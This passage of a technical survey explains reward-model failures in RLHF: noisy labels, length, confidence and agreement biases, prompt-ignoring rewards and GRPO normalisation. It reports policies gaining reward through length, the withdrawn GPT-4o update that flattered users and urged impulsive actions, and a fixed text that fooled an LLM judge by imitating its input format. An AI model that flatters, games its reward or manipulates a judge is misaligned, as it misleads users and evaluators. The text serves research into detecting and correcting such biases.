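Pan and colleagues tested this on three datasets, keeping 5% of the labels clean and corrupting the rest at rates that varied by sample. On HelpSteer, the share of variance in the clean test labels that the reward model explained rose from −0.187 without correction to 0.343 with it. (A negative value is worse than always predicting the average.) Correction with a single error rate for all samples raised it to only 0.100. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the share rose from 0.652 to 0.803. *CleanRM* also had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, though other methods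 had lower absolute error on each.

These results show that varying error rates matter when they are present, but Pan and colleagues created the variation themselves. Their "clean" labels were the datasets' original labels, including any mistakes. The method can only correct departures from the clean set, so it would preserve any misconception also reflected in those labels.

### What noisy labels do to the trained policy

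Accuracy alone can understate how much flipped labels affect a reward model. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. But their predicted preference probabilities moved towards 0.5, which is consistent with shrinking reward gaps.

But random guessing gives 50% accuracy. A reward model that keeps 90% of an original 70% accuracy is 63% accurate, which is 13 points above guessing instead of 20. By the earlier conversion from accuracy to correlation, the share of variation in scores explained by quality falls from 35% to 16%.

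Zhang and colleagues report that a reward model trained on noisy preferences substantially worsens the policy's performance after RLHF. They also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. With DPO, flipping 20% of the labels lowered the win rate on helpfulness from 86.0% to 83.5%, counting ties as half a win.

The harm from flipped labels seems to grow faster as the flip rate rises. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped a little at 45% noise. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO policies trained on flipped labels with one trained on clean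 labels. The win rate of the policies trained on flipped labels fell from 45.9% at a 10% flip rate to 34.5% at 30%.

Correcting errors that vary by sample also helps the policy. Pan and colleagues used their reward models to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, the policy scored 0.665 for safety with the uncorrected reward model and 0.794 with *CleanRM*. They don't report results for a policy trained on fully clean labels, so it isn't clear how much of the harm from label errors the correction removed.

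### When many noisy labels make a good judge

One reply to all this is that single labels needn't be reliable, because a reward model averages over thousands of them. For random flips, the reply is largely right. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) shows that, for a simple class of policies and a corrected loss, the estimation error grows at most in proportion to

√(d/n) / (1 − 2e)

where n is the number of labelled pairs and d the number of policy parameters. To make up for the noise in this bound, n must grow by 1/(1 − 2e)², the same factor as for randomly flipped rewards. Reward models can learn from very poor data, too. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), one still scored 0.757 on the RewardBench benchmark after half of its training labels had become arbitrary, against 0.532 when all of them had.

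Averaging fails when labellers share an error. If five people each have a 74% chance of choosing the better answer, and err independently, their majority is right 89% of the time. If a common misconception cuts each person's chance to 42%, the majority is right only 35% of the time, and adding more labellers lowers that figure further.

Averaged labels can also be accurate on broad questions while being wrong about particular answers. Jha found that expert and crowd labels ranked the six models in MultiPref identically, despite the disagreement over single items, but estimates that switching from one group to the other would change a ranking of ten models with probability 0.86. Scoring individual responses, as a reward model must, is harder than ranking models. A reward model can average only over pairs it treats as similar, so few labels inform its score for an answer to an unusual question.

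Differences in taste are another problem, because a reward model that captures the average preference perfectly may still serve many people badly. If 60% of users want brief answers and 40% want detailed ones, the fitted reward is only 0.41 higher for brief answers. Training on that reward makes answers briefer for everyone, unless the prompt reveals which kind the user wants.

Developers may do better to discard doubtful labels than to buy more. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on all of HH-RLHF's helpfulness data and another on a half-size subset of pairs that a reward model had learned easily and consistently. The policy trained with the smaller set won 40.7% of its comparisons and lost 21.6%, while the policy trained with the full set won 32.0% and lost 25.0%. However, a reward model that selects its own training data tends to keep the pairs that fit its existing errors.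 Zhang and colleagues therefore have two reward models select data for each other, which helps only where their mistakes differ.

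## Surface features that earn reward in place of substance

Researchers have studied length more than any other surface feature. Early RLHF made models noticeably wordier, and most researchers treated this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) instead measured how much of the reward gained in training came from length alone.

### How much of the gain was length

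Training Llama models with seven billion parameters on three preference datasets raised the average reward on all three, but it also lengthened the responses. They grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, which contains human judgements of long answers to open questions; from 203 to 257 on Stack, which takes its labels from upvotes on technical question sites; and from 59 to 94 on RLCD, which consists of conversations with synthetic labels.

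To measure how much of the reward gain came from longer responses, Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide. Responses in the same bucket have nearly the same length, so a rise in their average reward must come mostly from something other than length. Averaging these rises over the buckets, weighted by the number of responses in each, gives the gain that doesn't come from length. The rest of the gain comes from responses getting longer, because longer responses already scored higher before training.

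On WebGPT, standard training raised the reward by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within buckets of answers of similar length. Singhal and colleagues say that length explains 70% to 90% of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD, but their figures for standard training imply 98% on WebGPT and 73% on RLCD, compared with 47% on Stack. The 98% is uncertain because training lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few buckets held answers from both before and after. In a second run, a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and length still explained 85% of the gain.

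Stack differed partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before training, so the policy had little room to gain by writing more. Technical questions may also depend more on features other than length. But the Stack reward model was still strongly biased towards longer answers. Among answers to the same prompt, its scores correlated with length at 0.55, compared with 0.72 for the WebGPT model and 0.67 for the RLCD model.

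Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that depends only on length and peaks at a chosen target. Simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the untrained one 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. Training on length must have changed more than the length of the answers, because the longest of eight samples from the untrained model was preferred only 48%, 57% and 52% of the time, even though those samples were longer than the trained policy's answers on WebGPT and RLCD. Perhaps the KL penalty discouraged mere repetition. The similar results therefore don't show that the learned reward contributed only length. The judges were language models, which may favour longer answers themselves.

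When a reward model favours length, the reward still depends on what the policy does, but not on the substance of its answers. Similarly, a rat might get food for pressing one lever when the experimenter meant to reward it for pressing another.

### How a small imbalance became a strong bias

The preference labels favoured length only mildly, with the longer answer winning 55.7% of the comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. To see why reward still correlated so strongly with length, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward gap between the two answers in every training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed close to zero, which means the reward models learned little from most pairs. When the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not it was the one labelled as better, which suggests that length was easier to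 learn than other patterns in the data.

One remedy is to balance the data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones, but this worked well only on Stack. There, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the untrained model, and simulated judges preferred it to the standard RLHF policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length (it became −0.13), but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing, so equalizing wins doesn't remove everything that ties length to the labels.

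### Length in newer reward models

These results come from small models trained on open data from 2023. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one of which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They also included an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of language model.

One test of length bias used three answers to each of a set of school maths problems: a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer. These averaged 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. If length had no effect, a reward model would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with and without the padding. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance at scoring the unpadded correct answer above the wrong one, but it usually scored the padded version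 above the wrong one. Padding had the opposite effect on several newer models, making them more likely to score the wrong answer above the correct one.

A reward model can reasonably give a lower score to a solution padded to nearly three times the necessary length, but it shouldn't rank a correct answer below a wrong one. Fein and colleagues point out that developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove the preference for long answers, and suggest that this curation overcorrected.

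The direction of the bias also depends on the task. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of request, scores from the Llama-based Skywork model still rose with length, with a rank correlation of 0.27. The DeBERTa model's correlation was 0.61. These figures pool different prompts, though, and longer answers may belong to prompts with higher offsets. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 candidate answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation across all five reward models was only 0.10. This is a large fall from the within-prompt correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 for the reward models of 2023, although the comparison is rough because the candidate answers came from different policies.

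A low correlation can hide a strong effect over part of the range, because it measures only how well a straight line fits. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to the relation between length and score in reward models they trained. Scores rose almost in a straight line while responses were short, then levelled off, and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones. On such a curve, an extra sentence raises the score most when the answer is short, so the bias most affects questions that deserve a short reply, such as the leap-year question.

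### Formatting, confident tone and agreement

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as sources of bias alongside length, and counts each of them in a response. These features are hard to separate from length. In the leap-year example, the extra reward of 1.2 could come from the headings, the table or the number of words. An experiment to separate layout from length would have to change the layout while keeping the words the same.

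Fein and colleagues found that reward scores vary with a broader kind of style, which is how closely a response resembles a particular language model's writing. They measured this resemblance for ten language models by calculating how much more probable a response was under each model than under the others, and compared it with the scores of 4,800 responses. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4. Resemblance went with higher scores for some models and lower scores for others. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation in the ranking of scores.

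Confident wording has a larger measured effect. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five reward models tended to score a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, although the ideal ranking, from highest to lowest, is direct correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong and direct wrong. Hedging also reduced how often they scored a correct answer above a wrong one, by 22.6% on average.

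Confidence should earn reward only when the answer is correct, because then the reader is better off without the hedge. Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to the answers, and checked whether a reward model scored high confidence above low more often on questions it could answer correctly. The correlation was 0.35 for the best of the five models and zero for the DeBERTa model.

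Fein and colleagues tested agreement with the user in a similar way. They kept only the questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table shows how often each reward model then favoured the user's suggestion. The last column subtracts the first rate from the second to give a simple measure of how much the reward for agreeing depends on the user being right.

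| Reward model | User is wrong | User is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% | 72 points |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% | 59 points |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 100% | 41 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% | 41 points |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% | −3 points |

Even the best model favoured the wrong answer about a quarter of the time on questions it had got right before the user suggested an answer. The AllenAI model almost always favoured a correct suggestion, but it also favoured more than half of the wrong ones. The DeBERTa model failed to favour 40% of the correct suggestions, even though it had already scored those answers highest. Its scores seem to change whenever the user's message changes, so its 63% probably reflects instability more than deference.

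### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the damage, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

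In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. According to its later account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user ratings can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

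An example shows how this could happen, though its numbers are hypothetical because OpenAI did not publish its weights. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.5 above a flattering one, while the user ratings put the flattering answer 1.0 ahead. If the ratings have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by 0.5(1 − w) − w. Once w exceeds one third, the flattering answer gets the higher total, so training favours it even though neither signal has changed.

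OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead because of the user results. Those results also came partly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were likely to share the new reward signal's bias.

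This is the clearest public case of a surface feature earning reward in a widely used product, but the cause is uncertain because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says each change "may have played a part". It reports no training run without the rating signal, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed.

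### Reward that ignores the question

A reward model can also fail by judging responses without taking the prompt into account. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, explain why ordinary training allows this. The loss falls whenever the score of the chosen response rises relative to that of the rejected one, even if the model relies only on features of the responses. A preference dataset contains a tiny fraction of all possible responses, and a given pair usually appears with only one prompt, so the model never has to learn that the same pair would deserve the opposite ranking under another prompt.

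For example, a reward model could learn to score "Century years are leap years only if 400 divides them" above a rambling paragraph about February. That ranking would be right if the user had asked about leap years, but the model might also score the sentence higher when the user had asked why February is short.

Mao and colleagues tested whether the reward gap between two responses depends on how well each one answers its prompt. They took pairs of responses that a reward model had seen in training, replaced their prompt with other prompts from the same dataset, and recalculated the gap. If it did depend on this, the gap should change a great deal. In the reward model they show, QRM-Llama3-8B, the gaps stayed centred on their original values on two datasets.

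This evidence comes from one reward model, and a gap that survives the swap isn't always a mistake. When neither response is relevant to the new prompt, no ranking is clearly right, but the more accurate or better written response may still deserve a higher score, since a false statement about 1900 is false whatever the user asked. The test shows that the prompt contributed little to the gap, but not whether the gap came from substance or surface features.

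Mao and colleagues split the score into two parts:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

The prompt-free reward, r₂, depends only on the response, while the prompt-related reward, r₁, also depends on the prompt. Subtracting the average reward for a prompt during training removes any prompt offset but keeps the differences in prompt-free reward between responses, so a policy can still raise this reward by choosing different responses.

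### Separating the two parts

Mao and colleagues estimate the prompt-free reward of a response by averaging preferences over many prompts instead of scores, because preferences lie between zero and one, while a single extreme score can dominate an average. Suppose response A scores a million on one prompt in a thousand and zero on the rest, while response B scores zero on that one prompt and one on all the others. A's average score is 1,000 and B's is just under one, yet B is better on 999 of the 1,000 prompts.

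Write Δr for the reward gap between two responses, and Δr₂ for the part of the gap that is prompt-free. Mao and colleagues choose Δr₂ so that, once it has been subtracted, the preference averages exactly one half over the prompts:

average over prompts of 1 / (1 + exp(−[Δr(x) − Δr₂])) = 1/2

The rest of the gap then favours neither response without a particular prompt. The left side falls steadily as Δr₂ rises, so a computer can find the right value by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, with no extra reward model. Mao and colleagues derive the condition from information theory by requiring that the prompt-related preference carry no information about the prompt-free one but otherwise vary as much as possible.

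In the leap-year example, the long wrong answer scores 0.8 higher than the short correct one. If the gap is also 0.8 under every other prompt, Δr₂ is 0.8 and the prompt contributes nothing. If the gap is zero under other prompts and the original prompt has half the weight in the average, Δr₂ is 0.4 and the other 0.4 is prompt-related.

The size of the prompt-free part depends on how the prompts are weighted. In principle, each prompt's weight should reflect how probable the two responses are under that prompt. For most datasets nobody can calculate these probabilities, so Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight p and divide the rest equally among the others. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the prompt-free part of the same gap from 0.4 to 0.72. The split is therefore partly a convention, and is better for comparing pairs under one choice of p than for measuring how much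 of a score is independent of the prompt.

The training method only needs to compare pairs. At each step, it takes a batch of labelled pairs and calculates Δr₂, which is how much higher the chosen response's prompt-free reward is than the rejected one's. It updates the reward model only on pairs where this difference is small or negative, and returns the others to the pool to be tried again a limited number of times. If a reward model has begun to favour longer answers, it continues to train on pairs in which the shorter answer won, which counteracts the bias.

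Mao and colleagues first tested this on data they had biased so that the longer response won 80% of the comparisons. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8%, still not far above guessing. In another test, they added copies of some pairs with the labels reversed. Each copy's prompt also asked for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever made the reversed label correct. For a reward model that ignores prompts, the copies contradict the originals. Ordinary training reached 46.4%, while the new method reached 51.6%, close to the 52.0% achieved without the added pairs.

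The gains were larger with bigger models and ordinary data:

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy, Llama 3 8B | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| RewardBench accuracy, Mistral 7B | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, DPO | 30.5% | 39.5% | 40.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, best of 32 | 35.8% | 41.1% | 44.7% |

RRM is an earlier method that uses a causal analysis to add constructed prompt-response pairs to the training data. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, and the win rates in the table include its length correction. Best of 32 means sampling 32 answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. With DPO, RRM already gave most of the improvement. Mao and colleagues did not test the reward models in PPO or GRPO, where a policy has many more chances to exploit their remaining errors.

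Even when the prompt-free reward is low, the rest of the score may not reflect substance. Reward for agreeing with the user is prompt-related, because it depends on what the user said, so a reward model whose scores depend heavily on the prompt could still score flattery highest.

### One fixed answer to every question

In one experiment, a judge seems to have ignored the question altogether. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted one fixed text as the answer to all 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0. The judge, a version of GPT-4, compared it with another model's real answers. After the correction for length, the fixed text had a win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified entry from a real model.

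But the text was an attack on the judge. It imitated the format in which the judge receives the two answers, so the judge treated planted material as the answers it was supposed to compare. An automated search then improved the attack. Fixed texts that only praised themselves or claimed to meet every criterion won less than 1% of the time, which suggests that the judge normally took the question into account.

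We can also learn little from the experiment about a classic reward model, which scores one response at a time and has no template for comparing two. Generative reward models that compare answers may be more vulnerable, though Zheng and colleagues did not test whether a policy would discover such a text during RLHF. They do show a weakness in correcting for length after the fact, since the correction raised the short fixed text's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

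### Correcting the reward model

Besides balancing the labels by length, Singhal and colleagues added training pairs meant to make the reward model use the prompt. In each pair, the response labelled better had lost its original comparison, and the one labelled worse had won a comparison for a different prompt. Without the prompt, the second response would usually look better. On WebGPT, the added pairs cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to 0.35, while accuracy rose slightly, from 61.5% to 62.5%. The correlation also fell on Stack and RLCD without loss of accuracy. The policies improved less consistently. Simulated judges preferred the Stack policy to the standard one, but not the RLCD policy, which wrote longer answers than before.

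Other methods change how the reward model learns. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes ODIN as training separate outputs for length and quality, then discarding the length output before RLHF. Zhao and colleagues object that ODIN assumes a linear relation between length and score. Their method trains a small network to predict the score from length alone, allowing for nonlinear relations. The reward model then learns to match the preference labels while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. Training alternates between the two models, eight steps each, so that the small network's predictions reflect any bias that remains.

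This lowers accuracy on pairs in which the longer response won, raises it on pairs in which the shorter one won, and slightly lowers it overall. Zhao and colleagues argue that the overall drop is not a real loss, because longer responses won 58% of their test pairs, so a model could score 58% by ranking on length alone. Accuracy on such data does make a biased model look better than it is. However, some of the longer responses probably won because they contained more useful content, and removing every trace of length from the score also removes this evidence of quality.

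An information bottleneck is a more general remedy. It limits how much information about the prompt and response the reward model can use, while training the model to predict the labels as well as possible. This can remove details that do little to predict the labels. But if labellers favour long answers, length helps predict the labels, so the bottleneck is likely to keep it.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to strengthen the effect of the prompt instead of weakening each bias separately. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response. If a response addresses the question, the reconstruction should be close. The decoder learns from four responses to each prompt, so that features peculiar to one response tend to cancel out. They then train the reward model to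 give lower scores to responses with higher reconstruction error.

With this addition, RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. The decoder also favoured an original response over a rewrite with the same content but a different style 87.7% of the time. Yet it did no better than chance at telling chosen responses from rejected ones. Lu and colleagues see this as a strength, since the signal adds information that the labels lack. The result also shows that the decoder measures relevance rather than quality. Both leap-year answers are about leap years, so the decoder would do little to stop the wrong one from scoring higher. A safe refusal can also look less relevant than a harmful answer, so Lu and colleagues switch the correction off when the chosen response has a much larger reconstruction error than the rejected one.

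Developers can also correct a reward model after training. Fein and colleagues subtract the average internal activations for concise answers from those for verbose ones to get a direction that represents verbosity. They then remove that direction from the activations before the model computes its score. On RewardBench 2, this reduced the DeBERTa model's correlation with length from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

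When Fein and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to confidence, it helped some models and harmed others. At full strength, it raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. At half strength, it left the second model's correlation about the same. Removing the direction for agreement with the user reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but always had some other drawback, such as less agreement with right ones. This could be because the reward model represents "the user said this" in much the same way whether the user is right or wrong.

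### When a correction moves the bias

The simplest remedy is to subtract a length penalty from the reward during RLHF, without changing the reward model, as the Rufus-Air recipe does. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested what else such a penalty changes. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, using penalties of zero, four and eight points per 100 tokens, with four runs for each.

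With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on the free-form factual questions in TriviaQA fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Confidence also became less predictive of whether an answer was right. RLHF without the penalty had not changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed the same.

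"I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens long, so a length penalty of eight points per 100 tokens lowers the score by roughly 0.7 points. Reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower, and the penalty adds to the pressure to drop hedges. This explains the extra confidence, but less obviously the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may also leave out steps or facts that helped the policy reach the right answer, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

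Length is also tied to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Explaining why someone is wrong takes longer than agreeing, so a length penalty could encourage agreement, although they found no significant change in sycophancy in their GRPO experiment.

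A standard benchmark may not reveal any of this. Lamparth and colleagues applied an earlier correction for length to five reward models. The average size of the correlation between score and length, measured across all prompts together, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four newer models came to favour shorter answers, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the old one. Policies learn from comparisons within a prompt, so the pooled figure made the correction look successful even for the three models it had made more biased.

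They also prove that a good benchmark score alone can't establish that a correction worked. They construct four situations with the same reward model, correction and benchmark responses, but a different policy at the start of training. Every possible benchmark score is identical in all four, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of each response. After training, however, the correction has worked cleanly in the first, worked but strengthened another bias in the second, replaced one bias with another in the third, and only lowered quality in the fourth. The theorem shows only that such situations exist, so a benchmark can still be informative in practice.

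Developers can check whether a correction lowers quality or introduces a new bias by training policies with and without it, then comparing the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of their responses. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference learning. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, counting Lamparth and colleagues' own retests of two of the methods. Twelve others reported better responses from the trained policy but did not track enough other features to rule out a new bias. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence, which had changed in the length-penalty experiment.

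## Which score differences reach the policy

A reward model's preference for length can affect the policy only because the policy can vary the length of its answers. A prompt offset is the only part of the reward that the policy can't change by answering differently, because it adds the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt.

### Prompt offsets and baselines

Preference labels don't determine the offset, and *Poolwise* (2026) proves that ranking accuracy doesn't depend on it. Training a reward model to match ratings of single answers constrains the offset more, because the squared error grows when the model's average score for a prompt moves away from the average rating.

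The offset has no effect on the expected policy gradient either. For one prompt, that gradient is

E[r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)]

where ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make response y more likely. Adding an offset c(x) to every reward adds this term:

c(x) · E[∇log π(y|x)] = c(x) · ∇Σ π(y|x) = c(x) · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible responses always sum to one, so training can't make all of them more likely at once.

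In practice, training uses a small sample of responses, and the extra term rarely cancels within one. Suppose the policy gives the long wrong answer to the leap-year question half the time, for a reward of 2.0, and the short correct answer the other half, for a reward of 1.2. Suppose also that its only parameter is the log-odds of the long answer. Each sampled answer then moves this parameter in proportion to half the answer's reward, up for the long answer and down for the short one.

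| Reward used | Update from the long answer | Update from the short answer | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | +1.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Score plus 10 | +6.0 | −5.6 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Score minus the average score | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

An offset of 10 leaves the average update at 0.2, but training then needs about 53 times as many samples to estimate it equally well. Subtracting the average reward removes the offset and the noise it caused. (The noise falls to zero here only because the two answers are equally likely. With more varied responses, some sampling noise remains.)

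RLOO removes the offset exactly, because the offset appears both in a response's reward and in the average reward of the others. GRPO's group average includes the response itself, so subtracting it also removes the offset but gives a smaller advantage. With four responses, the result is three quarters of the RLOO advantage. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats methods that stop after subtracting a baseline as equivalent, apart from a constant factor that can be corrected by adjusting the learning rate.

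A single average over a batch of different prompts would work less well, because every response to a prompt with a high offset, even the worst one, would get a positive advantage. The effects of these offsets would still cancel on average, but they would add noise to each update.

### What group normalisation does to small gaps

GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a reward model gives four responses scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50. The standard deviation is about 0.007, so the advantages are 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. Scores of 0.50, 1.50, −0.50 and 0.50 are a hundred times more spread out but produce the same advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per prompt, normalisation keeps only the sign of the gap between their scores.

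A gap of 0.02 could easily be an error. If the four answers are equally good and the reward model slightly overrates a phrase in one of them, GRPO gives that phrase as large an advantage as it would give a real improvement.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each group counts, but not the ratio of real differences to errors within a group, since it scales both by the same factor. Suppose the score errors have a variance of 0.01 for each of two prompts. The responses to the first prompt also differ in quality, which adds a variance of 1, while the responses to the second are equally good. If training only subtracts the average, errors make up 2% of the total variance of the advantages. If it also divides by the standard deviation, both prompts count equally and errors make up about half.

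*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument for Bradley-Terry reward models and supports it with an experiment. Removing the division raised the policy's win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that compare answers, and made its answers more varied. The division made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

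With rewards of 0 and 1, the effect is limited. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes it as a bias towards very easy and very hard prompts. If seven of eight answers are right, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 in a group split four to four. But each of the seven right answers gets only +0.38, and the root-mean-square advantage is 1 in both groups. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the lopsided group's root-mean-square advantage would be smaller than the even group's by a factor of 1.51, and the division only removes that difference.

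Graded rewards have no such limit because their spread can be arbitrarily small. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studied language models that recommend lists of items, using several people's choices as the reference. If the reward is the share of people who named an item, an item named by one person in 40 can get the same advantage as one named by all 40. One training run with this reward diverged, with its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. The fortyfold amplification is a worst case, however. A different model trained well on the same kind of reward with a control on length, and dividing by the group's standard deviation helped.

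*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the sampling error of GRPO's gradient. For a prompt x with K sampled responses, the limit is proportional to

σ²(x) / (K · RV(x))

where σ²(x) is the noise in the reward and RV(x) is the reward variance, the variance of the rewards for that prompt. If the noise stays the same, halving the spread of the rewards quadruples the limit. A frozen reward model adds no such noise, because its errors are fixed.

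Normalisation can also turn randomness into a consistent bias. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studied policies that predict the probability of an uncertain event and found that the division made them overconfident. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and one response predicts 80% while another predicts 95%. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that a response gave to the actual outcome. The 95% prediction scores 0.17 higher when the event happens and 1.39 lower when it doesn't, so the 80% prediction scores 0.14 higher on average. But after normalisation, the higher-scoring response gets +1 and the other gets −1, however large the gap. The 95% prediction then has an average advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so the policy learns to prefer it.

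The simplest remedy is to drop the division, as a variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO does. Another is to divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch, which keeps the differences between prompts. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) also suggests discarding prompts with low reward variance and using reward models that separate responses better. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead uses a test based on how far a reward model's parameters would have to change to reverse the sign of an advantage. The test is easier to calculate without the division, which makes each advantage depend on the group's scores in a more complicated way.

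The benefit of dropping the division varies. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* reports one set of experiments in which normalisation changed GRPO's results by at most nine points. In a simpler case with a bonus for diversity, normalisation shifted the predicted balance between two answers by up to 0.19. Trained models with nine billion parameters ended up within 0.01 of the prediction.

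### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Without the division, small gaps cause the opposite problem, because the policy barely learns from them. Razin, Wang and colleagues analyse this problem in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two such responses:

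Var[r(x, y)] = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

The scores of the four earlier leap-year answers (1.2, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.4) have a variance of 0.27. The four nearly equal scores in the GRPO example have a variance of 0.00005.

Their main theorem gives a minimum time for the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount. This minimum is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The limit applies to both the score used in training and the intended outcome. It holds however accurate the reward model is, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the gaps between them.

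The limit exists because a small variance means a small gradient. Razin and colleagues also prove that the higher derivatives are small, so the gradient can't grow rapidly during training. The theorem covers ordinary language models but assumes exact gradients and very small steps. High variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

A second theorem compares two extreme reward models. One ranks every response correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce, so the policy can take arbitrarily long to improve. The other ranks almost all responses incorrectly but scores one very good response far above the rest, so the policy soon learns to produce it. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response.

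### An experiment with six reward models

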